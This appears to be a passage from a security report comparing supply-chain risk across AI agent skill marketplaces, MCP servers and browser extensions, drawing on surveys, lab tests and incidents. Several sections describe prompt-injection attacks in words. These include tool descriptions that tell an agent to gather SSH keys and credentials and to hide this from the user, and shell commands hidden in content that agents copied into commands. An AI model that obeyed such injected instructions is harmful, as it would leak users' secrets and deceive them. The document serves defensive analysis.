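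The scanner's verdicts were also inconsistent, with a second scan of 89 listings giving the same verdict only 84% of the time. Reading the files and running the skill seldom led to the same conclusion, and both methods flagged only 11 of the 336 listings that at least one flagged as a threat. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The authors warn against treating their rates as figures for whole marketplaces.

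### Mistakes by honest authors

A risky pattern is not necessarily a flaw that an attacker can use. Li, Guo and colleagues looked for usable flaws in all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub in March 2026 (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, November 2026). One researcher manually reviewed 3,428 flagged cases, and a second independently checked samples and every case of suspected unsafe code.

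In the registry, 1,555 skills depended on a package version with a publicly known flaw. Input from the agent could reach the flawed code in only 47 of these. The others often never loaded the package or never called the flawed function. Separately, 315 skills had unsafe code of their own, and 22 printed a password or key where the model would see it. Allowing for overlaps, 381 skills had at least one confirmed flaw, or 0.8% of the registry. This too is a minimum, since the main code scan covered only Python and JavaScript.

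Counting known flaws in dependencies therefore overstates how vulnerable a catalogue is. Flaws in the skills' own code deserve more attention, because the researchers could exploit 21 of the 22 they tried in a sandbox.

### Why the rates disagree

Pandey and colleagues call the match between the first study's 5.2% and the third's 5.4% weak evidence. It could easily be a coincidence. The first study counted dangerous patterns regardless of intent, the third relied on a model's judgement of intent, and the samples come from different months and partly different marketplaces. The first two studies make a better comparison because they used the same marketplaces a month apart. The first study's rate of 5.2% is 33 times the second's 0.16%, mainly because the second team required evidence of harmful behaviour.

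Even when researchers ask the same question, their estimates depend on which scanner they use. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the scanners that marketplaces use. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% for one scanner on the marketplace skills.sh to 41.9% for another on ClawHub. Of the 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

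The same researchers then had a model compare 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That is a share of flagged skills, so it isn't comparable to the 0.16%, which is a share of all skills. The researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a malicious skill if an attacker built a convincing project around it.

Deleted skills also distort the rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues could not examine the 7,353 skills that had disappeared before their analysis, and malicious skills are probably more likely than others to disappear. If the missing skills had high-severity patterns twice as often as the rest, the overall rate would rise from 5.2% to about 6.2%. The 157 malicious skills from the second study have since disappeared too, so a new survey of the same marketplaces would not count them, even though people who installed them may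 still have them.

Six months after their first survey, Li, Guo and colleagues found that 83% of the 381 vulnerable skills were still on ClawHub, and that people had downloaded the 381 skills 529,181 times. By then, developers had released new versions of more than half of the skills with vulnerable dependencies, but had upgraded or removed the dependency in only 1.7% of cases. A user who keeps everything up to date would therefore still have most of these flaws.

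A skill can also change after a survey has counted it as harmless. Skills.sh and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, send users to GitHub for the files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories, which a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account names. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to prevent an attack.

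### Twenty random installs

If a share *p* of skills is bad and a user installs *n* of them at random, the chance of getting at least one bad skill is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For twenty installs, the published rates give very different answers:

| Rate used | Share of skills | Chance of at least one in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed malicious, second study | 0.16% | 3.1% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 0.07% | 1.5% |
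| Any threat signal, most downloaded ClawHub group in the third study | 2.0% | 33% |
| Any threat signal, least downloaded ClawHub group in the third study | 4.6% | 61% |
| High-severity pattern, first study | 5.2% | 66% |

The 66% is the chance of installing something that deserves a closer look. Judging by the 87 skills the researchers examined, most of these findings would not be clearly malicious. The 3.1% is closer to what people mean by risk, though neither figure measures a real user's risk.

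People choose skills by function, popularity or recommendation rather than at random. On ClawHub, the third study found fewer threats among skills with more downloads, which would favour users who choose popular skills. It found no such trend on skillsmp.com, where the researchers had to use GitHub stars to measure popularity. Exposure rose with popularity on both marketplaces, probably because people like skills that can do more.

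Attackers take advantage of how people choose skills. In the second study, one publisher was responsible for 85 malicious skills, 54% of the malicious skills found, each imitating a different brand. Another attacker copied a legitimate PowerPoint skill almost word for word and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. The risk could therefore be much higher than 0.16% for someone who searches for a well-known company's skill, and lower for someone who follows a link from the company's own website.

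Bad skills also arrive in batches, but the formula treats each install as independent. Suppose a user takes all twenty skills from one publisher, and every publisher is either entirely honest or entirely malicious. The chance of installing any malicious skills would then be about 0.16% instead of 3.1%, but an unlucky user would have twenty of them. The risk also depends on when the user installs the skills. By Koi's count, about 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious at the start of February 2026. Twenty skills chosen at random then would have had a 92% chance of including at least one malicious skill.

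### Do small harnesses make a difference?

The same skill can run in a small harness or a large one. *Skill Roulette* (2026) studied how often agents use the skills they have, not whether those skills are safe. It used identical SKILL.md contents in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, changing only the folder where Claude Code looks for them. The format is clearly portable, so a malicious skill on a marketplace is available to users of all four. Marketplace rates alone therefore can't show whether a minimalist harness raises or lowers risk.

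These studies also leave out most of what Pi's users can install, since few packages in Pi's catalogue are labelled as skills. None of them measured how many Pi extensions are malicious or vulnerable.

Researchers have compared harnesses in the laboratory by giving them the same attacks. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), Codex had the best overall safety score of seven harnesses but the worst score for attacks through skills, where Claude Code did best. A harness that suits one model may also be a poor choice for another. In *SkillHarm* (2026), GPT-5.4 resisted malicious skills better in OpenCode than in Codex, but Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse against one type of attack in OpenCode than in Claude Code.

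These tests provide no evidence that a small core protects users by itself. Nanobot is a deliberately small agent whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, found it about as vulnerable as OpenClaw.

How the core handles a command can matter more than the core's size. Li, Guo and colleagues tested 200 flagged ClawHub skills with a live agent. They hid a shell command in the outside content the agent was working on, as an attacker might in the destination field of a travel e-mail. The agent often copied the text into the command that starts the skill. The hidden command ran in 97 of the 200 cases, almost always because the shell executed it before the skill started. More than half of those skills had no confirmed flaw of their own.

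The researchers then repeated the 97 successful attacks with two different tools. Ninety-two worked again with the ordinary shell tool, but only ten did with a tool that starts a program directly and passes the hidden command along as plain text. The maintainers of a harness could therefore prevent most of these attacks with little code and without changing any skills. Pi's bash tool, like the shell tools in most coding agents, works like the ordinary shell tool in the test. The test used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, so a current one might refuse more of the hidden commands. The larger GPT-4o rejected text that was obviously code.

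No published study seems to compare the people who use small and large harnesses. Such a study would have to record how many skills each person installs, how many of those are bad and what harm follows. Marketplace surveys help estimate how many skills are bad, and laboratory tests help estimate the harm. The size of the core is most likely to affect how many skills people install, because users of a small harness have more functions to add. If a Pi user needed twenty skills to get what a Claude Code user gets with ten, the Pi user would have a 3.1% chance of installing at least one confirmed malicious skill, at the second study's rate, and the Claude Code user a 1.6% chance. But a Pi user who downloads no skills, like Ronacher, would not face this risk.

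## MCP servers that change after they are approved

An MCP server sends its tool descriptions to the harness while the agent is working, and a remote server runs code that the user never receives. The descriptions and the remote code can both change after the user has agreed to connect the server, whereas the files of an installed skill stay the same until somebody replaces them.

### What the user agrees to

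Suppose a user wants their agent to send e-mail through an MCP server. If the server is a local program, the user approves a command, which typically downloads a package and starts it. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor show a consent dialog before a one-click installation, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that made such dialogs compulsory. If the server is a remote service, the user approves a web address and usually signs in. Either way, the user may also supply credentials, such as a key for the mail service.

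The server's tool descriptions also influence what the agent does, but the user has probably never read them.

| What the agent relies on | Local program | Remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Command or address | Fixed until someone edits the settings | Fixed until someone edits the settings |
| Code | Can change at the next start if the command names no version | The operator can change it at any time |
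| Tool descriptions | Can change with the code, or while the program runs | The operator can change them at any time |
| Credentials | The rights stay as granted, but new code can use them differently | The same |

Approving a server therefore fixes only its command or address and the extent of its credentials. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's tools to change over time. A server that supports change notifications should send one to subscribed clients when its tools change, but the client does not have to ask the user for approval again.

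Legitimate servers may change their tools for good reasons. One contributor to *MCP*, a Cursor forum thread about the editor ignoring change notifications, describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user signs in. If the harness ignores the notification that the tools have changed, the user has to restart the session to see the other tools.

A server's address could stay the same while the user's data went somewhere else. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes a 2026 flaw in the official Python toolkit for building MCP software. If an approved server redirected the client to another host, the client followed and sent its custom headers, which could contain an access key. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that malicious servers could also redirect the sign-in exchange and steal credentials.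 The toolkit's maintainers fixed this in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but developers whose harnesses used the toolkit still had to update it.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send e-mail from their software. It published an MCP server on GitHub but, Postmark says, had not published one on npm. Someone else did so under the same name, and The Hacker News (2025) gives these dates:

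- On 15 September 2025, a developer with 31 other npm packages uploaded postmark-mcp, a copy of Postmark's code.
- On 17 September, the developer released version 1.0.16, which added one line. It put the developer's own address in the BCC field of every e-mail, so that the developer received a hidden copy.
- On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malware.

Koi, the company that later named the ClawHavoc campaign, found the extra line after its scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The developer deleted the package from npm without answering Koi's questions, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding mail.

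The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, guessed that 20% of those were in active use, and concluded that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and it is probably too high. The developer released at least 16 versions, averaging about 100 downloads each, and some of those downloads may have come from automated scanners and mirrors. There seems to be no published count of confirmed victims.

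Koi describes a tool that worked flawlessly for 15 versions and had become part of developers' daily work, but according to the dates given by The Hacker News, those 15 versions spanned two days. Anyone who first installed the package after 17 September got the malicious version. The case is well known as an example of an update that made a harmless server malicious, but impersonation may have caused more of the harm, since a user who looked for the package in Postmark's own documentation would not have found it.

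Most of the protections described so far would have failed here. Showing the user every e-mail before passing it to the server would not have revealed the hidden recipient, because the server added it afterwards. A container would not have helped, since the server needed both the mail and permission to send it. Blocking every network address except Postmark's would probably have made no difference, because the copies went out as ordinary Postmark e-mails. Users who had installed the package had to remove it, search their mail logs for the developer's address and replace any passwords they had sent by e-mail.

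### Tool poisoning and the Deadbugz server

The attacker behind postmark-mcp changed the server's code. In tool poisoning, an attacker instead puts hostile instructions in a tool's description. This is a form of prompt injection, and it can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the model reads every tool's description. The attacker can also instruct the model to misuse another tool, such as the harness's own shell.

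In August 2026, the security company Pillar found an attacker combining tool poisoning with a delayed change. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server called "productivity-suite" that offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it began to return different descriptions and prompts. These told the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and shell command history, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who connected, tried each tool once and disconnected would have seen nothing wrong.

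The attacker tried to get the server into other people's projects. On 10 August, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the server's web address to a project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden Python file on the user's machine, and two were directory listings. If a maintainer had accepted one of the 17, people who opened the project in a harness that loads such settings could have connected to the server without choosing it. To guard against this, Pi asks users whether they trust a project.

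When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, maintainers had closed 19 without merging them, and four were still open. Fogel confirmed the switch by sending harmless text requests and reading the server's public source code, but does not report that any agent obeyed the instructions. Deadbugz is evidence that someone tried this attack in public, but it does not show that the attack harmed anyone.

The July 2026 specification forbids the behaviour Deadbugz relied on. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool lists may no longer vary between connections, and the rules for tools also forbid changing the lists as a side effect of other requests. An attacker can ignore these rules, so they would help only if harnesses checked for violations. A harness could, for example, fetch the list twice from different connections, but that would miss a server that changed its descriptions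 for everyone at once.

### 21,643 servers in the public registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change and how many have security weaknesses. Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, with 72,606 version records going back eleven months. He could fetch source code for 14,353 of the servers, and he used a scanner to search it for 31 risky patterns. He then checked by hand 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing.

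Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having changed "silently", because their identifiers stayed the same while their meaning or destination changed. This figure overstates the problem, because any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even a corrected spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. These descriptions are also from the registry listing, not the tool descriptions given to the model.

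More important for security, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved their remote service to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. At least half of the servers that changed in any way did so on the day they first appeared, so a user's review could be out of date within hours.

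The registry doesn't record tool descriptions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing servers, partly fills this gap with data from npm and the hosting service Smithery. Developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the servers' initial versions and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in three months. A stranger might take over an address that its owner has given up, as with the abandoned GitHub accounts behind some skills.

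Kraishan also scanned the servers for weaknesses and found a high-severity pattern in 11.1% of those with source code, or an estimated 7.6% after allowing for false alarms. Most of these servers accepted network connections without authentication. Of the findings he checked, 56% were real, but nobody else checked them. Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a high-severity pattern, perhaps because careless developers both make silent changes and leave weaknesses in their code.

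The scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers, and Kraishan calculates that the true rate of overt cases is unlikely to exceed 0.03%. But the scanner looked for poisoning in tool descriptions, which it could extract from only 4,238 code repositories. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.09% for those repositories. The scanner would also miss disguised instructions and anything a remote service adds to the code its developer published. Overt poisoning still seems to be rare in the registry, and a user is more likely to encounter a badly configured server.

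### Who would have to act

Several remedies exist, and each requires action from a different party. The two attacks are useful for checking these remedies because the attackers changed different things.

| Remedy | Who must act | Against postmark-mcp | Against Deadbugz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version | User | Protects people who had installed a harmless version | No use for a remote service |
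| Narrow credentials | User | Little help, as the server needed to send mail | Little help, as the agent's own tools can read the files |
| Renewed approval when tools change | Harness maintainer | No help, as only the code changed | Would expose the switch, if the user reads the new text |
| Publisher verification | Registry | Would have stopped the impersonation | Little help, as most of the pull requests bypassed registries |
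| Standard sign-in rules | Protocol's authors, then developers | No help | No help |

**Pinning** is the easiest of these for a user, who only has to add a version number to the command. But it doesn't freeze everything a server depends on. *ProbeID* (2026) reports that researchers repeated identical calls to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began behaving differently, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Pinning also leaves old flaws unfixed. Some users never chose the old version themselves. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data.

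Narrow credentials limit the damage from any server, whether its author is hostile or careless. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with a minimal set of rights and adding more when an operation needs them. It warns that a stolen token with broad rights gives access to unrelated data, and that revoking it disrupts everything that relied on it. If the email service offers send-only keys, using one would have prevented postmark-mcp from reading stored mail, but the server could still have copied new messages.

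The most direct remedy for tools that change after approval is to ask the user to approve them again. Fogel proposes that a harness should save a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask again before a changed tool can affect sensitive actions. This takes little code, so even a minimalist harness could include it. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of MCP threats published in March 2026, says that clients at the time did not alert users to such changes, though individual harnesses may have improved since.

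Asking users to approve every changed tool would mean a lot of questions. If tools change as often as *MCPEvol-Bench* found, a user with 40 tools would eventually have to approve about 13 modified ones, nearly all of them harmless. Showing only the changed words would make them easier to review. A harness could also test how a tool behaves instead of checking its text. In a simulated attack on 16 benchmark tasks, ProbeID's automatic check cut the number of corrupted calls from 93 to 20.

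Registries have done little checking so far. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of eleven public MCP registries accepted a malicious test server without review. Verifying that a publisher controls the brand it names would take a registry far less work than reading code. It would not prevent malicious updates if a verified developer turns hostile or loses control of an account. Browser stores have already had this problem with hijacked extension updates.

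MCP's sign-in rules became stricter in July 2026. A harness must now store credentials separately for each sign-in service and must not reuse them with another. If the service identifies itself in its reply, the harness must also check that it is the expected one. These rules stop tokens from reaching the wrong party, but the intended recipient can still misuse a token it receives.

Developers also have to implement the rules correctly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% let anyone see their tools without signing in. The researchers could test 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard that gives programs limited tokens instead of passwords, and all of them had at least one flaw. The study came before the July revision, so it doesn't show whether security has improved since then.

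### Command-line tools instead of MCP

Before Pi added MCP support, Zechner preferred small command-line programs with README files. For e-mail, such a program could be a short script that the agent runs from the shell to send one message through the mail service.

This removes the protocol and the descriptions that a harness would otherwise load into every session. It also gives the user a fixed text to review, because the model reads the same README until somebody replaces the file on disk. Deadbugz's switch would not work in its original form, but an attacker could still make the program print hostile instructions after its third run, since the harness appends a program's output to the prompt.

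The third-party code remains and runs with the same authority. The line that copied e-mails in postmark-mcp would have worked as well in a command-line program, and a user who installed that program from npm without specifying a version could have received the line the same way.

Replacing an MCP server with a command-line program may even remove some control. A harness can recognise a call to an MCP tool named "delete message" and ask the user about it, but with a command-line program it has to identify the deletion from the text of a shell command. Replacing a remote server also moves code that ran elsewhere onto the user's machine.

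As with Pi's extensions, the approach is safest when the user or the user's agent writes the program and the user reads it. The choice is less clear when a large service has its own official MCP server. The user already trusts that company with the data, and a home-made script may need a long-lived access key, while the official server would accept a token with narrower rights.

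## Browser extensions, from full privileges to reviewed permissions

Browser makers have dealt for about twenty years with add-ons that can do too much or that change after a user has approved them. Firefox began rather like a minimalist harness. Its developers wanted a leaner browser than its predecessor, the Mozilla Suite, and they left many functions to add-ons. At first users had to judge largely on their own whether those add-ons were safe, but browser vendors have since taken over part of that work.

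### Add-ons with the user's full rights

*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) explains that an old Firefox add-on could read and write any file its user could, and start other programs. The paper's main concern is that a hostile website could exploit a bug in a well-meaning developer's add-on to get the same rights over the user's computer.

Researchers analysed 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 of them (88%) needed less than the full set of privileges. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to suggest that most popular extensions had privileges they didn't need. In 19 of the 25 (76%), the developers had also used functions that were more powerful than the job required. Mozilla therefore couldn't withdraw the extra privileges without breaking extensions. Somebody first had to provide narrower functions, and developers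 then had to rewrite their code to use them.

Firefox also did not protect extensions from one another. One extension could silently modify another, according to Slashdot's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities In Firefox Extensions*, a discussion of research from 2009. *CrossFire*, by Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, described a subtler attack, in which a hostile extension performs no dangerous operations itself but calls the functions of a legitimate extension that does, so a reviewer who read only the hostile extension would have found little wrong with it. CMSWire reported that Mozilla's head of product for Firefox conceded that the design made such attacks possible. Pi's extensions share one process and likewise have no barrier between them.

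### How Chrome confines an extension

Google launched a different system for Chrome in 2009, using the design by Barth and colleagues. Suppose a developer writes an extension that converts the measurements on a recipe site. The developer lists the site, and any browser functions the extension needs, in a file called the manifest. Google reviews the extension both automatically and manually before publishing it. When a user installs it, Chrome shows the requested permissions, such as "Read and change your data on" followed by the site's name. The package carries a signature, so Chrome can detect tampering in transit.

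Chrome then runs the extension in two parts. A content script runs inside the recipe page, while a background part in a separate process holds the permissions. The content script can change the text of the page, but the page's own code cannot access the script's functions or variables. Chrome's developers call this "isolated worlds".

The extension can't read the user's files unless the user turns on that access, and it can start other programs only in a few ways, such as through a companion program already on the computer. Updates install automatically. But if a new version needs permissions the user hasn't granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees, according to the *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Chromium's maintainers, like Pi's, don't regard a malicious extension as a flaw in their product. They do accept reports that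 an extension has reached data without permission, which gives researchers a boundary to test.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested that boundary in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*. They watched the network traffic of the 50 most popular Chrome extensions of June 2011 and 50 random ones, read their source code and built working attacks. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the extensions. The popular extensions in the sample were no safer, as 22 of them had vulnerabilities, compared with 18 of the random ones.

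In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the background part. Without the permission system, each would have given the attacker all of the browser's privileges. With it, 12 extensions still exposed every website the user visited, but the other 15 exposed less, and four of those exposed nothing. Isolated worlds worked even better, as only three of the 100 extensions had a flaw in a content script. The division into two parts was less reliable. In 23 of the 61 extensions with apparently sound content scripts, the background part would perform some privileged operations for the script, so an attacker who took over the script could have used them too.

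This is good evidence that narrow permissions limit the damage from honest mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues left out malicious extensions because they thought those needed completely different tactics. An extension with permission for a site can read everything on it, including passwords, and isolated worlds were not designed to prevent this.

### What extension authors lost

Carlini and colleagues found that 31 of the 100 extensions had a flaw the developer could have avoided by following one of two basic rules, one of which was to use encrypted connections where they were available. The researchers therefore proposed compulsory bans. Two of these, on scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and on scripts embedded in an extension's pages, would have prevented 47 of the 50 most serious vulnerabilities. The second ban would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions, though their developers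 could have repaired all of them. Google began to impose such bans on some extensions with Chrome 18.

Mozilla's changes were more drastic. By 2016, ordinary versions of Firefox required Mozilla's signature on every add-on, including those that developers distributed from their own websites. Mozilla could also use a blocklist to disable bad add-ons in users' browsers. In November 2017, Firefox 57 dropped support for the old add-ons and accepted only WebExtensions, which declare permissions and use much the same functions as Chrome's extensions.

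Extension authors had been able to change almost any part of the browser, and the new rules ended that. Classic Theme Restorer, which brought back Firefox's earlier appearance, could not work under them. DownThemAll's developers had to rewrite the download manager, which returned in 2019 with fewer features. Central control also caused a new kind of failure in May 2019, when a certificate that Firefox used to check signatures expired and the browser disabled nearly all its users' add-ons until Mozilla sent out a fix.

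Google released Manifest V3, a stricter set of rules for Chrome extensions, in November 2020. Under the previous rules, an extension could download code from a server and run it, so it could run code that Google had not reviewed. Manifest V3 requires developers to put all the code in the extension's package. Ad blockers also can no longer inspect each network request and decide whether to block it. Instead, they give Chrome a list of rules, and Chrome does the blocking. uBlock Origin's developer released a reduced "Lite" version to fit these limits, while Mozilla kept the older method in Firefox. Chrome's limits on ad blockers improved privacy only modestly, because other extensions can still watch requests to the sites they have access to.

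The ban on outside code is also weaker than it sounds because, according to Chromium, it is a store rule that the browser doesn't enforce. For example, an extension can download commands disguised as data and run them with a small built-in interpreter. Attackers had little trouble with the new rules. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) found that by March 2024, 40% of the extensions Google had removed as malware, excluding those that replace the new-tab page, already used Manifest V3.

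### 280 million installs of malware

Chrome protects users from malicious extensions mainly through store review and removal. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, measured how well these worked between July 2020 and May 2023, using daily archived copies of the store's listings and Google's stated reasons for removing extensions. Google had removed 10,426 extensions as malware, and their user counts at the time of removal add up to 280 million. Extensions that broke other rules had 63 million users, and vulnerable ones had 3 million.

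Hsu and colleagues point out that these are not unique users. A person with three malicious extensions is counted three times, and so is someone with one extension on three computers, because the store counts active copies of Chrome. Google's labels are also uncertain. Moreno and colleagues found groups of nearly identical wallpaper extensions in which Google had labeled some as malware and others as minor violations. This makes the count of malicious extensions less certain, but affects the count of users less, because the two groups they discuss had only about 260,000 users in total.

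Malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues call this a lower bound, since an extension may have been harmful before that update. The figure could be too high for some extensions, because the old rules let an extension become malicious after that update by loading new code from a server. Moreno and colleagues, who followed 366,617 extensions over four years, found a median of 282 days for malware. Review before publication missed these extensions, and Google took most of a year to remove them.

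Users didn't notice much either. Among rated extensions, the median score was 5 out of 5 for extensions with no known problem and 4.997 for malware. Outside scanners were of little help. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, which ClawHub also uses, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. 95% had never been submitted there. Another 3% had been submitted, but no scanner flagged them.

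Google replied that less than 1% of the extensions in its store contained malware, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. This is consistent with the study, because the 10,426 malicious extensions were about 4% of all those in nearly three years of data, and only some of them were in the store at any one time. A small share can still do a lot of harm, since a quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users each.

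A simple improvement would be to compare new submissions with extensions that the store has already removed. Moreno and colleagues found 17,021 available extensions that probably broke the rules, and 86% of them were identical or extremely similar to earlier removals. Browser makers could also warn each other about malicious extensions. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, identified 11 that stayed in Microsoft's Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google had removed their Chrome versions as malware. When the researchers reported seven that were still harmful, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day. A malicious skill could easily stay in one marketplace after another has removed it, since several marketplaces list the same files.

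Removing an extension from a store doesn't necessarily remove it from a browser. Koi Security warns that removed extensions stay installed, whereas Moreno and colleagues report that Chrome has disabled known malware since version 117. Both can be right, because whether Chrome disables a removed extension depends on whether it is labelled as malware. Of the 216,299 removed extensions in Chaudhry and colleagues' data, only 3% had that label. Another 72% had no published reason for removal, which may mean that their authors withdrew them.

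### Cyberhaven's hijacked update

Cyberhaven sells software that protects companies' data. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the store listing for Cyberhaven's Chrome extension showed more than 400,000 users. On 24 December 2024, an attacker sent a phishing e-mail to the extension's public support address. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page for granting an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to the account.

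The employee agreed, which, according to Cyberhaven (2024), gave the attacker permission to publish in the Chrome Web Store. The employee had multi-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection, but Google showed no extra login prompt, and the attacker never needed the password. The attacker copied the real extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. This version passed Google's review, and Chrome began installing it automatically.

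The new code got its target website from the attacker's server. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was always Facebook. If the user was logged in to Facebook, the extension sent the attacker their access token, cookies and details of any advertising accounts. It also checked for QR codes whenever the user clicked on a page, probably to get past Facebook's login checks.

WinCert's *Cyberhaven Chrome extension breached* reports that the hostile version of the extension was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December until 2:50 a.m. the next day. Cyberhaven's own security team, not Google, noticed it after about 22 hours and removed it from the store within another hour. That is fast for the store, but the victims included people who had only left their browser running.

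The permission system probably gave users no warning. Chrome disables an update only if it needs new permissions, and an extension that monitors data across many websites would already have had access to Facebook. A signature would not have helped either, since the malicious version came from the real publisher's account. The wider phishing campaign compromised at least 16 extensions with over 600,000 users, according to an advisory from ADGM (2025), Abu Dhabi's financial centre. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) traces the campaign back several months.

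### ShadyPanda's years of good behaviour

The group that Koi named ShadyPanda was both publisher and attacker. Koi reported on 1 December 2025 that the group had published 145 extensions since 2018, 20 for Chrome and 125 for Edge. According to Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions*, the group's first known abuse came in 2023, when some extensions added tracking codes to shopping links to earn the group a commission.

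Five extensions with 300,000 users, including a cache cleaner called Clean Master, had worked normally since 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that an update in mid-2024 made them check a server every hour for new code and run whatever they received. They recorded the websites people visited and sent out the encrypted histories. A full review of Clean Master's code in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Koi's researcher told Information Age that Google had featured and verified some of ShadyPanda's extensions.

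Five Edge extensions from the same publisher collected browsing data from another four million people. One of them, WeTab, accounted for three million of those installs. Google had already removed the malicious Chrome extensions by the time of Koi's report, but the Edge ones were still available. Microsoft later removed them, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

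The case is stronger evidence than postmark-mcp that a long clean record is little assurance about the next update, because postmark-mcp turned hostile after two days. The group may not have planned the attack from the start. The dates also fit a publisher who ran honest extensions for years and then looked for ways to make money from them, which would be even harder for a reviewer to foresee.

The two incidents also call for different update policies. If browsers had waited two days before installing each new version, Cyberhaven's users would have been safe, because the hostile version lasted only 25 hours. The same wait would have made no real difference against ShadyPanda, and it would have delayed every security fix.

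### Larger cases in 2026

A later report by Koi, which Malpedia lists under 30 December 2025, attributed 8.8 million infected browsers to the same actor. In October 2026, John Tuckner of the security company Socket identified 319 Chrome extensions, with 13.4 million downloads, that redirected people's searches, according to Tom's Guide's *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users*. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the searches passed through the operators' servers and that the motive was advertising revenue. This is less damaging than a stolen login, but the operators could see what people searched for.

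A researcher known as Q Continuum monitored the network traffic of Chrome extensions and found 287 that sent out browsing histories or search results. Together they had 37.4 million downloads, the largest figure of the year, but they weren't all part of one campaign. Some only exposed the data through insecure connections, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data*. ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (2026) reports that at least 153 began sending it as soon as the user had installed them. Monitoring traffic could reveal behavior that reading code would miss, and a registry could monitor skills the same way by running them in a sandbox.

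Malicious extensions have also reached Firefox users. A campaign called GhostPoster involved 17 extensions across the Chrome, Firefox and Edge stores, some active since 2020, according to ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026).

### What agents can borrow

Browser vendors control how extensions reach users and what the extensions can do once they run. Harness maintainers and registries could copy much of the control over distribution, but the control over what running code can do is harder to transfer.

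| Browser remedy | Use for an agent's add-ons | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Works for any file that a harness loads | A hostile version from the real publisher's account |
| Central removal | Works if the harness checks a blocklist before loading add-ons | Anything the add-on has already installed elsewhere |
| Update control | Works for local files and packages | Changes on a remote server, and hostile updates that need no new rights |
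| Narrow permissions | Works in part, for add-ons that run separately | Extensions inside the harness, and anything with a shell |

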